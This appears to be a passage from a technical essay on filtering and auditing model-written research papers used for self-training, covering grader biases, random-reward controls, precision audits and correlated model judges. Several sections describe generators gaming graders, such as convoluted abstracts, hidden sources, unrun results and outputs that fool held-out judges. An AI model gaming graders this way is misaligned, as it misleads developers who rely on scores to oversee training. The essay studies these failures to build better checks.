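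Part of the difference arises because the experts' ratings were departmental averages, which weakens correlations. The pattern was similar in a smaller set of 3,000 articles with individual ratings, but those ratings were Thelwall's own estimates. The study also doesn't show that difficult language caused the higher scores. Difficult language may accompany something else that ChatGPT scores highly, such as technical content.

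A grader's weak stylistic preference does little harm as long as authors ignore it. Kousha and Thelwall warn that once scores matter, authors may change their style instead of improving their research. A human author might lengthen a few sentences, but a generator over-optimised for the grader's scores could write abstracts far more convoluted than any in the grader's training data.

The move from human-written to model-written papers also weakens signals that used to be reliable. When a human abstract reports a 15% saving, somebody has usually run the experiment, but a model can write the same sentence without running anything. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) tested whether a judge could tell from the text alone which research ideas had been carried out. For each of 26 early ideas, the judge compared the next version that the original researchers had carried out, shown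 without its results, with a model's quick, untested rewrite. It rated the untested rewrite more feasible in 16 cases and less feasible in 8. On overall quality, it preferred the researchers' version by 13 to 10. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the experiment shows only that this judge had no clear ability to tell the two apart.

In another case from the same work, the judge treated a citation of earlier research as a sign that an idea was unoriginal. Training on such judgements would reward a generator for hiding its sources. (Graders can also reward invented references, as the section on rubrics and model graders explains.)

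Rewriting every idea in neutral language before grading it removes some of these incentives. *TIGER* (2026) describes a generator trained to match the taste of a particular researcher. One model rewrites each idea plainly, a second scores the rewrite, and a third subtracts penalties for faults such as repeating existing work or planning an evaluation that does not fit the question. The rewrite should reduce the reward for persuasive wording, but it does not correct false claims. All three models also stay fixed during training, so they have the same weakness as a fixed rubric.

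Predictions can also fail because many papers compete for the same readers. Suppose 100 papers on a fashionable topic each receive 50 citations a year. A judge trained on those papers predicts 50 for every similar one. If a generator adds 900 similar papers and the total number of citations stays the same, the average falls to five. The judge would keep rewarding the topic until it was retrained on newer data. By then, many of the newer citations might come from model-written papers citing one another.

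A judge can become a common standard before anyone has settled these questions. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) uses Tong and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter judge to compare model-written research proposals with reconstructions of funded ones. The judge was trained on papers, so its accuracy on proposals is unknown. If developers also use its scores to train generators, high scores from that judge will no longer be independent evidence of good ideas.

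### Faster signals

Other signals arrive sooner than citations, but none arrives soon enough to use in a training step, so a developer would again have to train a grader to predict them. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Signal | Delay | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Years | Use and visibility among researchers |
| Review scores | Months | The opinion of a few experts who have read the paper |
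| Online attention | Days to weeks | Interest among journalists, social media users and others |
| Replication forecasts | Days to weeks | Whether experts expect the result to hold up |

Review scores come from people who have read the whole paper, but reviewers seldom rerun experiments. Online attention is the fastest signal but the least related to quality. The score in Tong and colleagues' test combines mentions in news reports, social media, policy documents, patents and blogs, and a paper can attract as many mentions for a mistake as for a discovery.

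The judge trained on citations also predicted review scores and online attention well. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned a general form of taste. The judge could equally have learned what makes a paper attract notice, since such papers tend to do well on all three measures. If so, a developer who combined the three signals would gain less than expected, because all three would share the same bias.

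What citing papers say may be more informative than how many there are. *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026) collects passages in which later papers describe the limitations of earlier ones, and trains a model to identify such limitations. If a later paper objected that the garbled-text study had never tested its method on clean text, that objection would become a training example, whereas counting citations would credit the study for it. These passages take as long to appear as citations do, but a model trained on them could be applied to new papers immediately.

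Only replication forecasts are directly about whether a result is true. In the projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used, experts traded bets on whether each study would replicate before anyone repeated it, and the final price was an estimate of the chance that it would. The prices predicted the outcomes well, even after the researchers allowed for the statistical power of the original studies. Papers that the experts doubted also had more citations, so the forecasts contained information that citation counts lacked.

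Forecast data is scarce. Tong and colleagues had 720,341 pairs of papers with known citations, whereas these forecasts covered 80 studies, none of them about training language models. A developer could commission new forecasts and test a random sample of the papers to settle the bets. For the garbled-text paper, experts could bet on whether the 15% saving would disappear on clean text. If the developer collected forecasts on 100 such papers and fully tested ten, at 480 processor-days each, the tests would take 4,800 processor-days, a tenth of the computing needed to test them all. The ten results would give a first indication of whether the experts' forecasts hold for model-written papers as well as human ones.

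## How can one tell whether a filter has worked?

A model trained on filtered papers may improve even if the filter didn't select good ones, because the model practiced writing papers or because the filter kept papers on easier questions. To tell whether the filter worked, the developer has to compare the result with training on unfiltered papers and measure how often the filter is wrong.

### Training without the filter

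The simplest control is to train a copy of the model on the same amount of unfiltered output. If the copy improves just as much, the filter added nothing.

A fairer control is a random selection with as many answers to each question as the filter kept. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a filter keeps eight of ten answers to each easy question and one of ten to each hard one. Then 89% of the kept answers are to easy questions, compared with half of an unfiltered sample. To test whether the filter picked better answers, the developer should pick eight answers at random for each easy question and one for each hard one. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent control replaces the score with a coin toss.

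Training on unfiltered output can help a great deal. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and trained the model on the rest. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on new problems. Adjusting the randomness of the original model's sampling without training it never raised its score above 43.5%. They explain that training on samples with the unlikely tokens cut off made the model more precise where only one token fits, while leaving it free to vary where several would work. If they had also used a filter, they could easily have credited it with the whole gain.

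By contrast, training on unfiltered solutions made Lee and Liang's smaller Qwen3 model worse at programming. The two studies used different problems and sampling settings, so a developer can't assume either result and has to run the control.

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest form of self-training in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, published in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They had two OLMo-2 models write a billion tokens of ordinary text, trained each model on its own text, and repeated this for three rounds. The table shows average scores on six standard tests for the runs in which the models wrote their training text without a prompt.

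| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| One round on its own text | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| Three rounds on its own text | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| One round on human-written text | 60.6 | 65.3 |

Starting each text with a few words from the original training data did not prevent the decline. The models also became worse at predicting the original data, as their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 11.0 to 11.8 for the smaller model and from 9.6 to 10.2 for the larger one. The larger model's perplexity fell to 9.3 after the first round, but the paper reports a slight rise for what seems to be the same model in its control experiment, so the drop may be an error.

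The result with human-written text makes it unlikely that the training settings caused the decline. Nakamura and colleagues also tried filtering three billion tokens written by the smaller model. They trained separately on the third that the model predicted best, the middle third and the third it predicted worst. The averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, no better than before training. They conclude that successful self-training depends on outside information that people build into the process. Their evidence supports this for unguided text and for a filter based on predictability, but they did not test a filter that checks whether the text is true.

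A filter also discards data, which may cancel out its benefit. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compared training on all of a teacher model's attempts at computer tasks with training only on those that passed a verifier. On one set, 25,400 verified attempts gave a score of 56.4, and all 35,100 gave 56.0. On a harder set, 3,500 verified attempts gave 55.4, and all 7,100 gave 53.2. The filtered sets did at least as well with less data, but the differences are roughly within the margins reported with the scores.

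Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if it relies on one training run. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) compared training on examples chosen by a verifier with training on examples the model chose itself, for repairing structured workflows. In the first run, the model trained on the verifier's choices solved 102 of 160 cases, and the model trained on self-chosen examples solved 69. A difference that large would arise by chance about twice in a million if the test cases were the only source of randomness, but that calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Of eight new runs with different random seeds, two clearly favoured the verifier, one favoured self-selection and five showed no detectable difference.

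### Why random rewards can raise scores

The random-reward control became important after Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using several rewards that had little to do with correctness (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025). The next table shows the gains they reported on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
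| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

Majority voting would look nearly as good as an answer key if there were no random-reward run to compare it with. Given that run, at most about six points of the improvement can be attributed to voting. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo-2 models.

Researchers still disagree about where the gains came from. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This favours habits the model already has. This model already reasoned by writing code without running it in 65% of its answers, and those answers tended to be correct more often. The share rose to over 90%.

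Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model had seen the test. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, but it never did so on a newer test. Part of the gain also came from a low starting point, because the standard chat format made the untrained model perform worse than it could. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

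Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs with the same Qwen model, and training without it often worked better. A strong model derived from Llama also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before its training became unstable. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. But a random reward gives right and wrong answers the same average advantage, so this seems to explain why strong models suffer less harm rather than why they improve. The paper also cites Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation.

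The newest account puts more emphasis on what the model has already learned. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo-2 model on the same responses with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of general pre-training, and the other had trained on a further five billion tokens of more task-focused text. Over 16 runs on the later version's responses, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. They also saw gains on synthetic problems, which memorised test answers cannot fully explain. Their larger gains, such as a rise from 13.5% to 80%, come from the best of many runs.

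In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider the question open. They recommend running random-reward and format-reward controls, trying several model families, and using tests newer than the models. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so much of the evidence on imperfect rewards comes from the family in which random rewards work best.

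A random reward might similarly strengthen a model's habit of writing in the form of a research paper. Graders would probably give the resulting papers higher marks, so a developer who trains on rubric scores needs the random-reward control that *DR Tulu* included.

### Auditing what the filter accepts and rejects

Controls show whether filtering helped, but they are a slow way to find out what is wrong with a filter. A developer can also measure the filter's mistakes directly, which is worth doing because precision, the share of kept outputs that are correct, seems to matter a great deal. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes a model that trained on its own programs, selected by filters of varying precision. As precision rose from 25% to 100%, performance on new tasks rose at a roughly constant rate.

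Suppose a filter accepts 200 of 1,000 papers. Experts examine 100 of the accepted papers, chosen at random, and find that 90 are sound. The precision is then about 90%, but the sample leaves some uncertainty. For an observed share $\hat q$ in a sample of $n$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat q + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 83% to 94%.

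The developer also needs to audit the rejected papers, because auditing only the accepted ones can't reveal how much good work the filter threw away. If the experts examine 100 of the 800 rejected papers and find three sound ones, the filter has rejected about 24 sound papers in all. It accepted about 180, so $\phi$ is 180/204, or 88%. It accepted about 20 flawed papers and rejected about 776, so $\psi$ is 20/796, or 2.5%. But the interval for three in 100 runs from 1% to 8.5%, so the filter may have rejected from 8 to 68 sound papers. Even if the other figures were exact, $\phi$ could be as low as 73% or as high as 96%.

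Audits of rejected work can show that a filter is rejecting many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that automatic checkers had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. Most of the correct answers differed from the reference answer only in language, formatting or notation.

### When the auditors are wrong

Experts make mistakes too. Let $a$ be the share of sound papers that the auditors call sound and $b$ the share of flawed papers that they call sound. If they approve a share $o$ of the sample, the true share of sound papers is

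$$q = \frac{o-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose the auditors approve 98% of the sound papers and half of the flawed ones. An approval rate of 90% then means only 83% of the accepted papers are sound. The interval becomes 68% to 93%, about twice as wide as before, and it would be wider still if it included the uncertainty in the developer's estimates of $a$ and $b$. Auditing more papers would narrow the interval but not correct the auditors' bias.

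Even careful auditors could miss half of the flaws in accepted papers, because these are the flaws the filter missed, and they are likely to be harder for people to see as well. The developer should therefore estimate $b$ from accepted papers, for example by having some of them checked with full experiments. The auditors should see accepted and rejected papers mixed together, without the filter's verdicts.

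Auditors can also mistake correct work for wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, 15.3% of the programs that a model wrote for one benchmark passed the benchmark's original tests but failed a more thorough set. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. A developer who trusted the thorough tests would have concluded that the original tests passed about twice as many wrong programs as they did.

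An audit also goes out of date as the generator changes. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier without access to reference answers accepted 32% of the incorrect answers from a weak generator and 83% of those from a strong one. They recommend measuring both error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training.

### Planting errors

Planting errors lets a developer test a filter against known answers without having experts judge every paper. The developer takes papers believed to be sound, makes a copy of each with one deliberate error, and runs the filter on both versions. If the filter accepts 90% of the originals and 40% of the altered copies, its false acceptance rate is 40% for the kind of error planted. The originals are needed because a filter that rejected everything would catch every planted error.

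A good planted error changes the meaning of a paper without looking out of place. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* changed "we train on distinct splits with no overlap" to "we train and evaluate on the same split", while another section still described the separate data. Litvak found that the errors in an early version of his test were so basic that the models caught nearly all of them, so he made the test harder by deleting information, such as the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. Zubeldia and colleagues varied the severity of each error, and almost every reviewing system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. A developer therefore needs to know how subtle the errors were to interpret a catch rate.

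Detection rates vary widely between tests. In *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713 papers with errors that undermined a main claim, GPT-5 identified 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports that the best of several reviewing systems listed 27% of 115 planted errors as weaknesses. Some of the errors it missed appeared in its working notes but not in its final review. A developer should therefore test the filter's final decision, because noting a flaw has no effect if the paper still passes.

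Planted errors may also occur in different proportions from real ones, as Litvak acknowledges. Suppose a filter catches 90% of faulty statistics and 20% of missing control experiments. If the developer plants equal numbers of each, the filter catches 55%. If four in five flawed papers from the generator lack a control experiment and the rest have faulty statistics, it catches only 34% of them. An expert audit can establish the real proportions, and the developer can then plant enough errors of each kind to measure precisely how often the filter catches that kind.

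### Questions whose answers are hidden

A developer can also test a filter on questions that researchers have recently answered, as long as the generator and the grader haven't seen the answers. The generator writes papers on these questions, the filter accepts some, and the developer compares their conclusions with the published results. Unlike planting errors, this tests the filter on mistakes the generator actually makes.

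Two studies described earlier used parts of this method. Kirgis and colleagues took their research questions from papers that were not yet public, and Tong and colleagues tested their citation judge on papers that appeared after the original model's release. Neither study used the answers to estimate how often a filter accepts false conclusions. A developer could do that for the garbled-text paper by using questions about training data whose answers a laboratory has established with large experiments but not yet published.

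The developer should check that the answers are hidden from the model. They could adapt Wu and colleagues' test for memorised problems by giving the model the first part of the published abstract and checking whether it can complete the rest. A model that fails could still have learned the result from a talk or a discussion online.

For questions that are still open, the developer can record the filter's decisions now and compare them with the answers once they are known. If the questions in 30 accepted papers are settled within a year and 24 of those papers turn out to be right, the interval for precision runs from 63% to 90%. This estimate applies only to questions that can be settled within a year, which are probably easier than the rest. An expert would still need to check some of these papers, because the published answer may be wrong and a paper can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

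### Cheap tests first

No single proxy covers everything that makes a paper good, so a developer will usually combine several. The order in which the developer applies them affects how much computation they take. Reproducing the main measurement in 1,000 papers like the one on garbled text would take 80,000 processor-days. If reading the code first eliminated 60% of the papers, reproducing the rest would take 32,000.

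The least expensive test should not always go first, because it may reject too few papers. Suppose test A costs $10 per paper and rejects half of the papers, while test B costs $4 and rejects a tenth. Running A first costs an average of $12 per paper, since only half go on to B. Running B first costs $13. If each test rejects the same share of papers in either order, running the tests from the lowest to the highest ratio of cost to share rejected gives the lowest average cost.

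In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a model writes its own practice questions, which then pass through two filters. The first estimates whether a question and its answer are well-formed. The second has the model attempt the question repeatedly and discards it if every attempt gives the expected answer, since the model has nothing left to learn from it. Filtering in this order avoids repeated attempts at badly posed questions.

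*VeriSciQA* (2025) compares using one filter with using two on questions about figures in scientific papers. A text-based filter removed some questions, then one that used the figures removed 64% of the rest. The researchers trained a model on the same number of questions from each stage, 20,272.

| Training questions | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | −0.37 |
| After the text-based filter | +0.24 |
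| After both filters | +2.05 |

The combination clearly did better than the text-based filter alone. But without a run that used only the figure-based filter, we cannot tell whether the text-based one contributed anything. In Lee and Liang's comparison, three kinds of self-check did better than repeated checks of correctness alone, which also favours combining filters.

An external check can add more than another check by the same model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that rewarded the majority answer only if it had a Lean proof. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained with the true answers.

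### Reject for faults, rank for merit

Clear faults and merit call for different rules, because a weighted average of the two can hide a fatal fault such as invented data. A developer can reject papers with such faults outright, then rank the rest by importance, originality or strength of argument. These rankings are noisier than judgments about clear faults, so they should affect how much weight a paper gets in training rather than whether it is included.

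Some evidence for this comes from mathematics. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier approved were correct. Training with a majority vote weighted by the verifier's verdicts still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding the answers it rejected made the results worse. A verifier that is often wrong can therefore be useful for weighting votes even when it is too unreliable to decide which answers to discard.

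### When evidence multiplies

If a paper passes several tests, the odds that it is sound are

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{passes all})}{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{passes all})} = \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\phi_1}{\psi_1}\times\frac{\phi_2}{\psi_2}\times\cdots$$

provided that the tests make their mistakes independently. Suppose the odds start at 1:4 and a paper passes a reproduction of its main result, a rubric grader and a critic, with ratios of 3, 2 and 2. The odds rise to 3:1, or 75%. If the critic is the same model as the grader and always agrees with it, the critic adds no information. The true odds are then 3:2, or 60%.

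Tests are independent here if, among sound papers, passing one test doesn't make passing another more likely, and the same is true among flawed papers. Across all papers, the results should be correlated, because every test is meant to detect soundness. Correlation within either group is a problem, and can arise when two graders both trust fluent writing.

Model graders often fail this condition. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on about 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of $\rho = 0.39$, so the number of independent votes they were worth was

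$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

All nine members of the panel were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. A unanimous verdict from the panel is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears. Critics can also share blind spots.

The developer can avoid assuming independence by measuring each test on papers that have passed the earlier ones. Suppose a rubric grader accepts 80% of sound papers and 40% of flawed ones, and a critic always agrees with it. The critic accepts every paper that the grader accepted, so the ratio of its acceptance rates for sound and flawed papers is 1, and multiplying by it changes nothing. Ratios measured this way can always be multiplied, but measuring them requires auditing more papers because few flawed papers reach the later tests. Training can also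 change the ratios, since the generator learns to write papers that pass all the tests at once.

### When to stop

A held-out grader can indicate when further training has stopped helping. At regular intervals, such as every 20 steps, the developer scores the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts with both graders. If the training grader's score keeps rising but the held-out grader's score has not improved for several checks, the developer stops training and returns to the version with the best held-out score. Goel and colleagues saw the scores diverge this way after about 120 steps of training on research plans.

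The best held-out score will be partly luck because it is the highest of many, so the developer needs to measure the final result on a separate set of prompts, preferably with a different grader.

A held-out grader can fail in the same way as the training grader. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training against stronger, reasoning-based judges produced outputs that also fooled the trusted judge kept for evaluation. Reproduced experiments, planted errors and questions with hidden answers depend less on a model's judgment, so they make better tests even if the developer can use them only occasionally.

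Auditing at every check would soon use up the experts' time, so the developer could save expert audits for the points where the graders disagree. An audit when the held-out score levels off could show whether the latest papers are better than the earlier ones or just more likely to pass the filter. If experts find 90 of 100 accepted papers sound early in training and 80 of 100 later, the ten-point fall is two standard errors, about the smallest change that samples of this size can reliably show.
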